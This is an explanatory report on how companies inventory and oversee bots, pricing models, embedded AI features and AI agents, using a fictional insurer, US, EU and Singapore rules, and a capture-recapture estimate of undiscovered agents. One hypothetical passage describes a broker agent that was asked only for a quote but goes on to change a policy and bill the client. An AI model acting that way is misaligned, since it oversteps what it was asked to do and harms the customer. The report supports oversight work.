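# How companies track and oversee their bots, algorithms and AI agents

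## Bots, algorithms and AI agents in a company

Large companies leave much of their office work to software that runs with little human attention. Some of it copies data from one screen to another, and some sets prices, sorts applications or flags suspicious payments. In the past few years, a growing share has used language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft text, answer questions and carry out whole tasks. Overseeing this software is ordinary management work. Someone keeps a list of what the company runs, checks that each item does its job, looks into failures and switches off what nobody needs any more. The work has become harder mainly because many more people can now create such software. Ten years ago it usually took a programmer, but now an office worker can often do it in an afternoon by describing a task in plain language.

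A fictional insurer helps show the differences between these programs. It has 5,000 staff and sells home and motor cover, mostly through independent brokers. It has a bot that enters claims, a model that prices policies, a summary button in its customer software and an AI agent that answers brokers. Any of these can be called a "system". Every detail about the insurer is invented, but its systems break in common ways.

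### Four kinds of system at one insurer

A bot is a program that carries out a fixed sequence of steps in other software. The usual technique is robotic process automation (RPA), in which the program works through the same screens as a human clerk: it finds a field, types a value and presses a button. Every few minutes the insurer's claims bot opens a mailbox, reads the policy number, date and amount from each emailed form, logs in to the claims software and fills in the same eleven fields. An automation developer built it, with a licence for the RPA software and a login that the IT department had to grant, so IT at least had a chance to hear of it. (Some RPA products also let office staff record their own clicks, and then IT may hear nothing.)

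When the supplier of the claims software moves the "date of loss" field to another page, the bot cannot find it and stops. Staff can see the problem by mid-morning, when a queue of unentered claims has built up. It is worse if a new field appears where the old one was, since the bot may type dates into the wrong box for a week before anyone notices. Either way, the insurer can reconstruct events fairly well, because the RPA software logs each step and the claims software records each entry under the account that made it. But if the developer took a shortcut and gave the bot a clerk's login, the claims software will record the bot's entries as the clerk's.

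The pricing model never stops in this way. A model is a statistical or machine-learning method that turns input data into an estimate, score or decision, and businesspeople who say "the algorithm" usually mean a model. The insurer's actuaries and data scientists fitted theirs to past claims. It uses a driver's age, address, car and claims history to estimate the driver's yearly claims cost. Suppose that the average estimate was $400 when they built it, and that the insurer charges $520 to cover its expenses and profit as well. Repair costs then rise until the true average is $480. The model's average estimate is still $400 and the price is still $520, so the amount left for expenses and profit falls from $120 to $40 per policy. No error message appears. The finance department may be the first to notice, and only after months, because claims take that long to arrive and settle.

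This is called drift, a change over time in a system's input data or in how its outputs relate to real outcomes. The insurer can store every quote with its inputs and the version of the model that produced it, but the record of a $520 quote doesn't show whether the quote was right. Someone has to compare the estimates with the claims that followed. Madhu Narasimhan, chief information officer of the US kidney-care company DaVita, said in Healthcare Innovation's *DaVita CIO on Building the Infrastructure for AI Success* that the company checks its models periodically for drift and bias. He said it would treat a report of wrong answers like any other breakdown of a live system, but had not yet received such a report.

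The insurer's summary button is an embedded AI feature, an AI function that a vendor has added to software the company already uses. Call-centre staff found the button after a routine update. It condenses a customer's history into a paragraph. The vendor had switched it on by default, and an administrator could have switched it off after reading the release notes. The summary can leave out important facts, such as an open complaint. The button can also suddenly start behaving differently, because the vendor may replace the language model behind it while nothing changes at the insurer. The vendor holds most of the technical record. The insurer may find only a record that an employee opened a customer's file, and perhaps a pasted paragraph with no sign of where it came from.

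Such features may well reach more companies than agents do. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* reports a 2026 Goldman Sachs survey in which 54% of the owners who used AI did so through features of their existing software and 18% used agentic AI. The respondents had all been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they do not represent small businesses in general, let alone large ones. The distinction between the two categories is also becoming less clear. Gartner (2025), a research firm that sells companies advice on these matters, forecast that 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in August 2025.

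An AI agent is built on a language model, chooses its own steps and acts through software tools. For example, a broker might ask an insurer what it would cost to add a client's son to her policy from Monday. The agent's software passes the message to the language model with a list of tools for looking up a policy, pricing a change, making the change and sending a reply. The model outputs a request to use one of the tools, and the software runs it and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model produces an answer for the broker. Because nobody writes the sequence of steps in advance, one agent can handle questions that would each have needed a separate bot.

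This is also why the agent may take a step that nobody planned. The broker asked only for a price, but the agent might look up the policy, price the change and then make it, adding cover for the son and billing the client for something she never agreed to. Nothing would have crashed, and the agent would have had permission for every step. Of the four kinds of system, an agent can leave the fullest record, a trace that lists its inputs, model calls, tool calls and results in chronological order. But it does so only if the person who set it up switched on recording, and in this case that person was an assistant in the broker department.

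Real requests often involve more than one of these categories. The agent receives the broker's question and calls the pricing model. Six months later, the bot enters a claim on the policy, and a call-centre worker then reads a summary of the case. If the customer complains that she paid the wrong amount, the fault could lie in any of these four steps.

### From programs as workers to agents that staff build

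The idea that such programs need managers dates back to at least 2016, when the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly set it out in an essay for MIT Sloan Management Review, *Managing the Bots That Are Managing the Business*. The magazine had asked contributors how technology would change management within five years, and O'Reilly answered by pointing to Google, Facebook and Amazon. In his view, the programs at these companies are the workers, because they deliver the search results, news and product suggestions. The programmers, conventionally seen as workers who produce software as a factory produces goods, are the programs' managers. Each day they review market data on how the programs have performed and respond with small changes to the code.

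O'Reilly's picture depends on the fact that the people who supervised the programs had also written them, worked for the same company, and saw results at once. Most of the difficulty in overseeing systems today comes from cases where this is no longer true.

Robotic process automation (RPA) first weakened the connection between the people who make a program and the people who use it. RPA spread through banks, insurers and other companies with large back offices during the 2010s, largely because their core software was old and costly to replace, and a bot that typed into the old screens was cheaper. A developer, often from a consultancy, would build the bot and then leave for other work. An insurer's claims department, for example, then depended on a program it could not repair. Companies have since created jobs, with various new titles, for people who look after such programs. The makers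 of embedded features work for a different company.

Agents that staff build without code have taken this further. In *Oops*, an article for the news site Futurism, Landymore relays several cases from a Wall Street Journal report. Michael Friedlander, chief information officer for the Americas at Magnum Ice Cream, complained that tools such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork let anyone make an agent, so many employees would probably end up with the same ones. He expected the company would have to merge and centralise them, and he worried about security and the cost of each run. An executive at the credit-scoring company FICO spoke proudly of 3,500 employees, at every level, who create dozens of new agents every day.

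"Dozens" means at least 24 agents a day, or about 6,000 over a year of 250 working days, which is 1.7 for each employee. At the same rate per employee, the invented insurer would gain about 8,600 a year. FICO's figure comes from an executive who was boasting, and it doesn't show how many of the agents are still in use a month later. Unused agents still matter if they keep their access to company data.

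### How many agents, and in how many companies

DaVita has given the largest count of any named company in these reports. According to Landymore, Narasimhan told the Journal that DaVita's employees have created more than 10,000 agents. This is also a count of agents created, and DaVita uses the word "agent" broadly. Narasimhan told Healthcare Innovation that the word can cover an assistant, a program with a bounded task, or an autonomous system that strings actions together by itself, and that DaVita was "definitely not in that third arena". Some of the 10,000 may therefore be closer to a saved set of instructions for a chatbot than to the insurer's broker agent.

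Surveys give much smaller numbers. An IBM article on agent sprawl (growth in the number of agents beyond what a company can track or manage) cites a 2026 Salesforce report in which the average organisation used about 12 agents, half of them cut off from the rest. KPMG's *from agent sprawl to enterprise outcomes* describes dozens of agents per organisation and in some cases hundreds or thousands. All three firms sell products or advice for managing agents. Company size explains part of the gap between 12 and 10,000. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in what people count. An IT manager who answers a survey will think of the agents that IT launched, while a platform's tally includes every agent that any employee ever saved.

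The most widely circulated figure is a forecast from April, in which Gartner (2026) predicted that the average global Fortune 500 company would have more than 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. That is at least a 10,000-fold increase in three years, and would mean three agents per person at a company with 50,000 staff. Gartner's announcement contains no method, definition of an agent or range of uncertainty, so readers cannot check the number. In July Gartner (2026) also predicted that agents in sales departments would outnumber salespeople ten to one by 2028, while fewer than 40% of salespeople would say that agents had made them more productive. DaVita and FICO are better evidence for the more modest claim that a company can have thousands of agents once it lets all its staff build them.

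The US Census Bureau, a public source with no product to sell, measures how many companies use AI through its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which questions a sample of businesses every two weeks. In the latest results, for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0% of employer businesses said they had used AI in some business function, according to a tabulation in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* by the consultancy Kent Applied. A year earlier the figure was 17.3%.

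Comparisons with earlier figures need care because the Census Bureau has changed the question twice. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 3.7% of firms said yes in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025, when the Bureau was asking about AI "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it began to ask about any business function, and the rate jumped to about 18%. Willison (2026) found in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that since 19 October 2026 the questionnaire has used the term "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", after a presidential order renamed the technology for federal agencies. The last figure under the old name was 24.6%.

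AI use is much more common among firms that resemble the invented insurer. Willison calculated an average rate of 40.7% for businesses with 250 or more employees over the six surveys to early October. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported a rate of 33.9% for finance and insurance firms of all sizes in early May. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper that draws on the same survey, found rates of 50% to 60% among very large firms in finance, information and professional services around the turn of the year. However, 57% of firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions.

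The measured share of firms using AI also depends on who answers the survey. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. Its countries, mix of firms and wording differ from those of the Census survey, so the two figures can both be correct.

The Census figure also counts firms, not systems, so a company with one chatbot subscription counts the same as DaVita. The insurer's claims bot would probably not count at all, since it follows a script and involves no AI. Some firms cannot say whether they use AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in the first survey with the new name. Nobody has established that the name caused the rise.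 The 9.6% matters more, because even under the familiar wording nearly one business in ten could not say whether it had used AI in the previous two weeks.

### What oversight has to answer

The insurer may have thousands of systems, which can go wrong in four very different ways. To track and oversee them, it has to answer five questions.

1. What is running? The insurer can count its bots from its RPA licences. No such list exists for embedded features, or for agents, which many companies cannot yet list in full.
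2. Who answers for it? The actuaries look after the pricing model. The assistant who set up the broker agent has since moved to another department.
3. Is it working? A bot can run every night without an error and still fill in the wrong box, and a model's prices look the same in a good year and a bad one.
4. What did it do? A client who has received a bill for cover that she never ordered will want to know which steps the agent took, and on whose request.
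5. Who can stop it? Somebody needs both the technical means and the authority, and also a plan for the work itself. If the insurer switches off the claims bot on a Monday morning, clerks have to type in the claims by Monday afternoon.

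## Deciding which systems must be recorded

Before the insurer can list its running systems, it has to decide what belongs in the inventory, which records the company's systems and the facts about each. This is hard because the obvious definitions are either too narrow or too wide.

Suppose the risk department asks every team to list its "AI models". The actuaries list the pricing model, and the data scientists add eleven more. The operations team leaves out the claims bot because it uses no AI. The call centre leaves out the summary button because nobody there thinks of it as a model. The assistant who set up the broker agent may not receive the request, and if she does, she leaves the agent out because she thinks of it as a chatbot. The final list has twelve entries, all for systems that specialists already look after, and omits the broker agent even though it can add cover to a policy.

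Next year the department asks instead for "any tool that turns data into a result we use at work". That definition covers the agent and the bot, but also every spreadsheet that contains a formula. If 2,000 of the 5,000 staff keep five such spreadsheets each, the inventory gains 10,000 entries. At half an hour per entry, recording them takes 5,000 hours, or about three people's work for a year, and most of that time is spent on spreadsheets for stationery orders and meeting-room bookings. Nobody will review 10,000 entries with much care, even though a few of them matter. One spreadsheet may calculate how much money the insurer sets aside for unpaid claims, and a wrong cell there could cost more than anything the summary button does.

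Both requests sort systems by how they work, which is a poor guide to how much harm they can do.

### Grading by consequence

A better test starts from what could go wrong. In a November 2026 framework for its examiners, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, suggests classifying a system by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank has transferred to it and how closely people oversee it, with less weight on technical sophistication (OCC, 2026). In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

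The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists other factors that examiners may consider, including whether the bank can reverse an action, how sensitive the data are and how far the system's permissions extend. The framework also has four illustrative tiers. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), Tier 1 is for systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or money, and Tier 4 is for uses that people control and that expose no customer or financial data. The OCC gives no scoring formula, so a company that wants to use tiers has to write its own rule for assigning systems to them.

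The insurer could manage with three questions, which anyone who builds or buys a system can answer in a few minutes:

1. Does its output settle, or weigh heavily in, a price, a payment, a claim, a job or the company's accounts?
2. Can it reach customer files, staff files or confidential company data?
3. Can it change a business record, send a message outside the company or move money without a person approving that step?

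A system gets a full entry in the inventory if it can act without approval, or if it both influences decisions and has access to sensitive data. A system that only influences decisions, or only has access to such data, gets an entry of a few lines. A system that does none of these things gets no entry of its own, although the tool that staff used to build it still has one.

Under this rule the claims bot gets a full entry. It decides nothing, but it writes to the claims records all day and nobody approves each change. The pricing model cannot act alone, but it sets prices from customers' personal data, so it gets a full entry too. The broker agent also gets one, because all three answers are yes. The summary button gets a short entry, because it reads customer files but the call-centre worker decides what to do. If the insurer began to settle complaints based on the summaries, the button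 would need a full entry. The insurer must also record the spreadsheet for unpaid claims, but not the stationery orders.

Recording only some agents saves a lot of time when staff can build their own. At FICO's reported rate, the insurer would gain about 8,600 agents a year, and recording them all at half an hour each would take 4,300 hours. If nine in ten only reword text or reformat notes and can't access anything sensitive, the insurer would have 860 to record, which would take 430 hours. The nine-in-ten figure is a guess, and the insurer would have to check it against what its agents can access.

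That check matters because people tend to answer such questions by describing what they meant a system to do. The assistant would say that her agent quotes prices, as she intended, but she also gave it a tool for changing policies. The insurer should therefore answer the questions about data and actions from the system's permissions, and ask its builder only about its purpose.

Grades also go out of date when systems change. An agent that tidies meeting notes poses little risk until someone connects it to a shared mailbox. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that, under the OCC's framework, a bank may assess each use before launch and again after any material change. A company can do the same for its own agents, but less easily for embedded features.

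Grading systems one at a time also misses what they have in common. If 200 low-grade agents use the same language model and the supplier replaces that model, all 200 may start to behave differently on the same day. Bank supervisors call this aggregate risk and have for years asked banks to consider it.

### What US bank supervisors count as a model

Banks have had to decide what belongs in an inventory for much longer than most companies. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance, known as SR 11-7, on model risk, the harm that can follow when people misuse a model or rely on one that is wrong. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, adopted the guidance in 2017.

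FDIC (2024) defines a model as a quantitative method, system or approach that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs can be based partly or wholly on expert judgement, as long as the output is quantitative. This definition is wide enough that a spreadsheet projecting next year's loan losses from a few assumed growth rates would probably count.

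On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced this guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), attached to letter SR 26-2. A model now has to be a "complex" quantitative method. The new definition excludes deterministic rule-based processes, software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, and simple arithmetic such as the sums in a spreadsheet. According to a comparison by the law firm Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a smaller change also narrows the definition, because a method that applies only "mathematical" theories no longer qualifies.

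Under the new definition, a bank no longer has to record 10,000 spreadsheets as models, but it can also leave out some systems that matter. For example, a script that releases every payment under a fixed limit is a rule-based process, so it does not count as a model, however much money passes through it.

The agencies have also loosened what they expect of the inventory. Under the 2011 text, banks "should maintain" information on models in use, in development or recently retired. One party had to keep a firm-wide inventory, even if each line of business had its own, and internal auditors were to assess whether it was accurate and complete. The 2026 text describes a comprehensive inventory as "common industry practice" and adds that an effective one holds enough information to understand the models' individual and combined risks. Its passage on inventories no longer mentions retired models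 or a party responsible for the firm-wide inventory. Retired models can still matter, for example when a customer complains in March about a price from a model that the company switched off in January.

The two texts are closer on monitoring. SR 26-2 describes checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or markets change. If it does not, the bank may adjust the model's output, recalibrate the model or build a new one. If the insurer did the same, it would compare the pricing model's average estimate of $400 with the claims that followed and act on the $80 gap.

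How often a bank does this depends partly on the model's materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, for example the size of the loan portfolio it affects. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and models that help to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk rank higher. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may need only to identify the model, watch its performance and notice if its use grows, much like the insurer's short entry.

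The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, though a smaller bank with many complex models may also need it. The guidance is not enforceable. The agencies write that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

The most important exclusion for this subject is in a footnote, which places generative and agentic AI outside the guidance because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The insurer's summary button and its broker agent both rely on such models. A bank's own risk management should still determine what controls they need, but the agencies gave no advice on what those controls might be. Machine learning that is neither generative nor agentic remains within scope.

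### What the agencies have issued since April

The three agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, according to the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). That joint request does not seem to have appeared. The FDIC has published its own request on how it examines banks' information technology. That request mentions agentic AI among the new threats but covers technology risk in general, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

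*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published in Khaleej Times, cites unnamed sources who say the three agencies have begun asking banks what limits they place on AI agents, whether they can audit an agent's decisions and how they would shut one down. The agencies declined to comment. A bank would struggle to answer these questions about agents it has not listed.

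The OCC then issued its framework on 4 November. The OCC was the first federal bank regulator to publish one specifically for AI, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026). (The title uses the US government's new name for AI.) The OCC describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems and leaves other models to the April guidance. The framework covers national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks, so it fills the gap only for institutions the OCC supervises.

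The framework does not require banks to keep an inventory. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a "complete inventory" may support a bank's governance, and the bank may use it to link each system's permitted uses to its owner and degree of autonomy. The OCC has told examiners that it does not expect banks to use the framework for self-assessment, but Jones Day expects examiners to refer to the framework in coming examinations. This gives banks a practical reason to read it.

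The OCC's position on plain scripted bots is unclear. In April it joined the other agencies in excluding deterministic rule-based processes, but in November its example of a system that may be riskier than it looks was a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions. A bot like the one that enters claims may or may not count as such an agent, so a bank could read the two documents together and conclude that neither covers its bots.

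It is easier to decide whether to record embedded AI features, at least under the advice that banks now receive. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* warns that if a company says it uses no AI, state examiners may ask for its software and vendor inventories, because a vendor may have added AI in a routine update. In PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations*, the law firm Polsinelli recommends that banks also catalogue the AI features inside third-party products. This is a lawyer's recommendation, not a rule, but following it would have put the summary button in the inventory.

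### Trading firms, high-risk AI and government agencies

Companies that trade by algorithm in the European Union have firmer duties. RTS 6, a European Commission regulation that has applied since January 2018, binds investment firms whose software determines details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human involvement. It does not cover software that only passes orders on to an exchange. Like the three questions above, this test depends on what the software determines, so the same rules apply to a simple script and a neural network.

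Each year the firm must review and validate its trading systems, algorithms and strategies, along with its governance and business continuity plans. Its risk managers write a validation report, which senior management must approve. The firm needs to count the algorithms and strategies it runs in parallel, because the self-assessment takes that number into account. It must also be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once, and to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. A firm would struggle to do any of this without an inventory, though RTS 6 does not require a document by that name.

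Britain carried RTS 6 into its own law when it left the EU. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, is more explicit about lists. In SS5/18, its 2018 supervisory statement on algorithmic trading, it said it expects firms to keep an inventory of their trading algorithms and the controls on them. The statement is not law, but a supervisor can ask a firm why it has not followed it.

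The EU's AI Act covers many more industries, but most of its duties for companies that use AI apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that sort job applications, judge a person's creditworthiness, or assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. Under Article 26, the user of a high-risk system, called a deployer in the Act, must follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. The deployer must monitor the system and, if it finds a serious risk, suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep any system-generated logs under its control for at least six months.

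These duties will bind deployers in the EU, and some outside it if people in the EU use the system's output. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with the higher limit applying to large companies. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts.

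The Act does not require private companies to list all the AI they use, but they have to find their high-risk systems, and some of these will be features embedded in other software. If an update that the insurer had not requested gave its recruitment software a button that ranked applicants, the insurer could become the deployer of a high-risk system.

The rule closest to a general duty to keep an inventory applies to US federal agencies, not companies. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, requires most agencies to list their uses of AI at least once a year and publish a version of the list. Agencies must also apply extra safeguards, such as testing before launch and continued monitoring, to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum's definition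 of AI excludes robotic process automation and other systems that only follow human-written rules, so a federal office that ran the claims bot would not have to list it.

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. It advises companies to assess an agent's risks before launch, limit the tools and data it can reach, keep a named person accountable, and make sure users know what the agent can do. The risk factors it lists include how sensitive the data is, whether the agent can change records or only read them, and whether people can undo its actions. The framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally responsible for what their agents do.

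### The insurer's four systems against these rules

The bank rules don't apply to insurers, and the insurer is not a federal agency or a trading firm. The table therefore shows which of the company's four systems each rule would cover if that rule applied to the company.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | Claims bot | Pricing model | Summary button | Broker agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (2011 to April 2026) | US banks, as guidance | No: makes no estimate | Yes | No: output is text | Doubtful |
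| SR 26-2 (since April 2026) | Nobody strictly; aimed at US banks above $30 billion | No: follows fixed rules | Yes | No: generative AI | No: agentic AI |
| OCC framework (November 2026) | Nobody; a guide for examiners | Unclear | No: left to SR 26-2 | Yes | Yes |
| RTS 6 | Investment firms that trade by algorithm; binding | No | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk AI; binding from December 2027 | No: not AI | No: home and motor cover are not on the list | No | No |
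| M-25-21 | US federal agencies; binding | No: scripted automation | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Singapore's agentic framework | Nobody; voluntary | No | No | No | Yes |
| The three questions | The insurer, if it adopts them | Full entry | Full entry | Short entry | Full entry |

The pricing model would become high-risk under the AI Act if the insurer began selling life or health insurance to individuals. For now, neither RTS 6 nor the AI Act, the rules that bind private companies, would require the insurer to record any of its four systems. Other laws, particularly data-protection law and insurance supervisors' rules, may still require records of some of them. The claims bot has the weakest coverage because no outside rule in the table clearly includes it.

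## Finding systems already in use

The insurer now has a rule for what to record, but it still has to find the systems the rule covers. Its IT department's configuration management database lists the company's servers, network equipment and software, but it will include very few agents. According to David Baum in TechTarget's *The AI agent governance gap*, this is because an agent is not a server and has no network address of its own. It is not an application either, since one piece of bought software may contain five or ten AI features, each with its own access to data. And although an agent often works through somebody's account, it does not behave like a user. Baum runs Roval, which sells software for governing agents, so he has an interest in making older tools look inadequate. His description still fits the broker agent, which runs on a supplier's platform under the assistant's login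 and is not listed in the IT department's database.

The insurer therefore has to look for signs of its systems in records it keeps for other purposes, and to ask its staff.

### Asking staff and checking payments

Asking teams what they use takes the least work. The insurer sends each team a short form and adds the answers to the inventory. Asking about "AI" is likely to miss systems, as the request for "AI models" did. It works better to ask about the work itself, for example whether anything in the team sends messages, changes records or prepares decisions automatically.

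Declarations can show what a system is for and who relies on it, which logs rarely record. They can also reveal a tool that somebody runs from a private account. They miss systems that people have forgotten or would rather not admit to, and those whose makers have left. Baum says that developers often build agents that do real work, then move to another job and forget to switch them off. Declarations intrude little on privacy because staff choose what to disclose, but staff will disclose less if they expect punishment. The insurer could promise not to punish anyone for a tool they declare within the next month.

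Payments leave a more reliable record. The finance department can search supplier invoices, company-card statements and expense claims for the names of AI suppliers. If it finds eleven people claiming $20 a month for a chatbot subscription, nine of them in the same claims team, the insurer knows where to ask more questions. But this search misses every free tool and anything inside a subscription the company already pays for. The insurer gets one monthly invoice for the platform that hosts the broker agent, however many agents staff have built, and the summary button added nothing to the bill for the customer software. Finance staff already handle these records, so searching them only for supplier names intrudes little on privacy, whereas reading every expense claim in full would also reveal who claimed for counselling.

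### Reading sign-in and network logs

In most large companies, staff sign in to many applications through a single identity system, which logs the account, the application and the time. The same system usually stores app permissions. When an employee connects a meeting note-taker to her calendar, she sees a request to let the tool read her calendar and mail. Clicking "Allow" creates a standing permission, and the system records the tool's name, the data it can reach and the date. This list is especially useful to the insurer, which can use it to help identify the tools with access to customer files instead of relying on anyone's memory.

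Sign-in logs miss tools that staff open with a private email address. They also record the broker agent's work as the assistant's, just as they record a bot's work as a clerk's when it uses the clerk's login. Baum points out that identity software does not show when something is using a person's permissions automatically, 200 times an hour. A reviewer could search for accounts that are busy at 3 a.m. or never pause, but that search would also show when each employee starts work, takes lunch and goes home. The insurer can avoid most of this intrusion by exporting only the list of permissions and checking one person's sign-ins only when it cannot explain a tool any other way.

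Network logs record which internet addresses the company's devices contact, when, and how much data they exchange. If a server in the claims department contacts a language-model supplier every ten minutes all night, it is probably running an agent. The logs also show which public chatbots staff visit from their desks. They don't cover phones on mobile data or home computers, and they don't reveal systems that run wholly on a vendor's servers. For example, if a call-centre worker uses an AI summary feature built into the customer software, the log shows only a connection to that software, as it would if she had opened a file.

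Because web traffic is encrypted, the logs also don't show whether an employee pasted in a customer's medical report or asked for a recipe. A company can install software that decrypts the traffic, but then it can also read what staff write to their banks and doctors. This intrudes on staff privacy more than any other method described here. In Germany, works councils, which employees elect to represent them, have a legal say over technical systems that can monitor staff, so a company there may have to negotiate before it turns on such software.

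### Scanning devices, code and agent platforms

The software that manages company laptops can list their programs, browser extensions and scheduled tasks. A scan of the company's code repositories searches for libraries that call language models and for the secret keys that model suppliers issue to customers. An IBM article on agent sprawl also suggests automated scans of cloud environments and APIs, the interfaces through which one program calls another.

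Scans are the best way to find forgotten projects left by former developers. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, unknown agents turned up most often in internal automation or scripting environments, at 51%. Language-model platforms followed at 47%, then bought software with built-in automation and developers' own workflows, at 40% each. Respondents could evidently name several places, so a company that searched only one would miss many agents.

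Scans miss tools that run entirely in a browser and code that people keep on their own machines. They also produce false alarms, since a library in an old folder may just be left over from an experiment two years ago. A list of the programs on a laptop can also reveal private information about its user, such as an illness that one of the apps helps manage. The insurer should therefore scan only machines it owns and report only programs that match a list of AI tools.

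Finally, most platforms for building agents without code give an administrator a list of their agents, often with each one's maker, creation date, last run and connected tools. (Baum warns that some vendors charge extra for this.) The insurer's list would include the broker agent under the assistant's name, along with the policy-changing tool that she would leave out of her own description. It would also include agents that nobody has used for months. But each list covers only one platform and gives little information about purpose, so an agent called "Test 4" might be answering brokers all day. Few employees would mind an administrator seeing who built what, but an administrator who opens the agents' conversations sees much more.

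If the insurer could start with only two methods, platform lists and app permissions would be a sensible choice. Both show what a system can access, and neither requires the company to monitor people at work.

### Merging the lists

Each method misses whole groups of systems, so adding another method works better than doing one more thoroughly. A longer form still won't reach the developer who left last year, and a more detailed network log won't show an agent that works only inside a vendor's platform. The insurer gains most from combining sources that miss different systems, although a few embedded features appear in none of them.

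The combined list contains duplicates. The same agent might appear as "Broker helper" on the assistant's form, as "BrokerQuote_v2 (copy)" on the platform's list and as an app permission under her name, so a count of the rows would include it three times.

1. Decide what counts as one agent. If 30 people use the same agent, it is one entry with 30 users. If somebody copies it and gives the copy a new tool, the copy needs its own entry because it can do different damage.
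2. Match the entries on identifiers that people rarely change, such as the platform's number for the agent, the account it signs in with or the key it uses.
3. Compare the remaining entries by maker, connected tools and creation date, and ask the maker about doubtful pairs.
4. Keep a note of every source that found each agent, because the overlap between sources helps to estimate how many agents all of them missed.

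Suppose the insurer does this only for its agents. Staff declare 120, and the sign-in and network logs show 150. Sixty agents are on both lists, so the insurer knows of 120 + 150 − 60 = 210 agents.

### Estimating what every method missed

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If half the marked fish turn up in the second batch, that batch probably holds about half of all the fish in the lake. The method works with any two lists of the same population.

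Here the declared agents are the marked fish. The logs caught 60 of the 120 declared agents, which is half. If they also caught half of all the other agents, then the 150 agents in the logs are half of the total, and the insurer has about 300. The statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a small correction that makes the estimate more reliable when the overlap is small:

Estimated total = (first list + 1) × (second list + 1) ÷ (overlap + 1) − 1

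For the insurer, that gives (121 × 151 ÷ 61) − 1, or about 299 agents. The insurer knows of 210, so about 90 remain unseen. Chance affects which agents each method finds, and the usual formula for this error gives a 95% range of about 258 to 339 total agents, or roughly 50 to 130 unseen.

The calculation assumes that the two methods are independent, so an agent on one list is as likely as any other agent to be on the second. This is rarely quite true. Staff filling in the form will probably remember a busy agent that a whole department relies on, and that agent also leaves plenty of entries in the logs. An agent that one person runs once a month may be missing from both lists. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If the insurer really had 400 agents, two independent lists of 120 and 150 would share about 45. The busy agents could raise the overlap to 60, and the formula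 would then give 299, about 100 too few.

The estimate can also be too high. Staff may leave out agents that IT has already approved, assuming that IT knows about them. Those agents will be in the logs but not on the forms, so the overlap shrinks. With an overlap of 40, the same two lists would give an estimate of about 445. Poor matching also raises the estimate. If the insurer failed to recognise ten of the 60 shared agents under their different names, it would count 220 known agents and estimate a total of 357. The two lists should also cover the same dates, since logs for the past year will include many agents that staff had already switched off and had no reason to declare.

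The formula also leaves out agents that neither method can find. Suppose another 100 agents run from private accounts on private phones, and their makers would never declare them. The counts would still be 120, 150 and 60, and the estimate would still be 299. In most companies, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum, because agents that people choose not to declare also tend to be hard to find in logs.

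The insurer can easily check this estimate against a third source. If 299 is right, the insurer has already found about 70% of its agents. Suppose it obtains an administrator's list that it has not yet used, covering one platform and containing 80 agents. About 56 of them should already be among the 210. If only 30 are, the estimate is probably much too low for that platform, and the insurer should keep looking. With three or more lists, statisticians can also fit models that allow for some dependence between the lists, though these models need more data and assumptions of their own.

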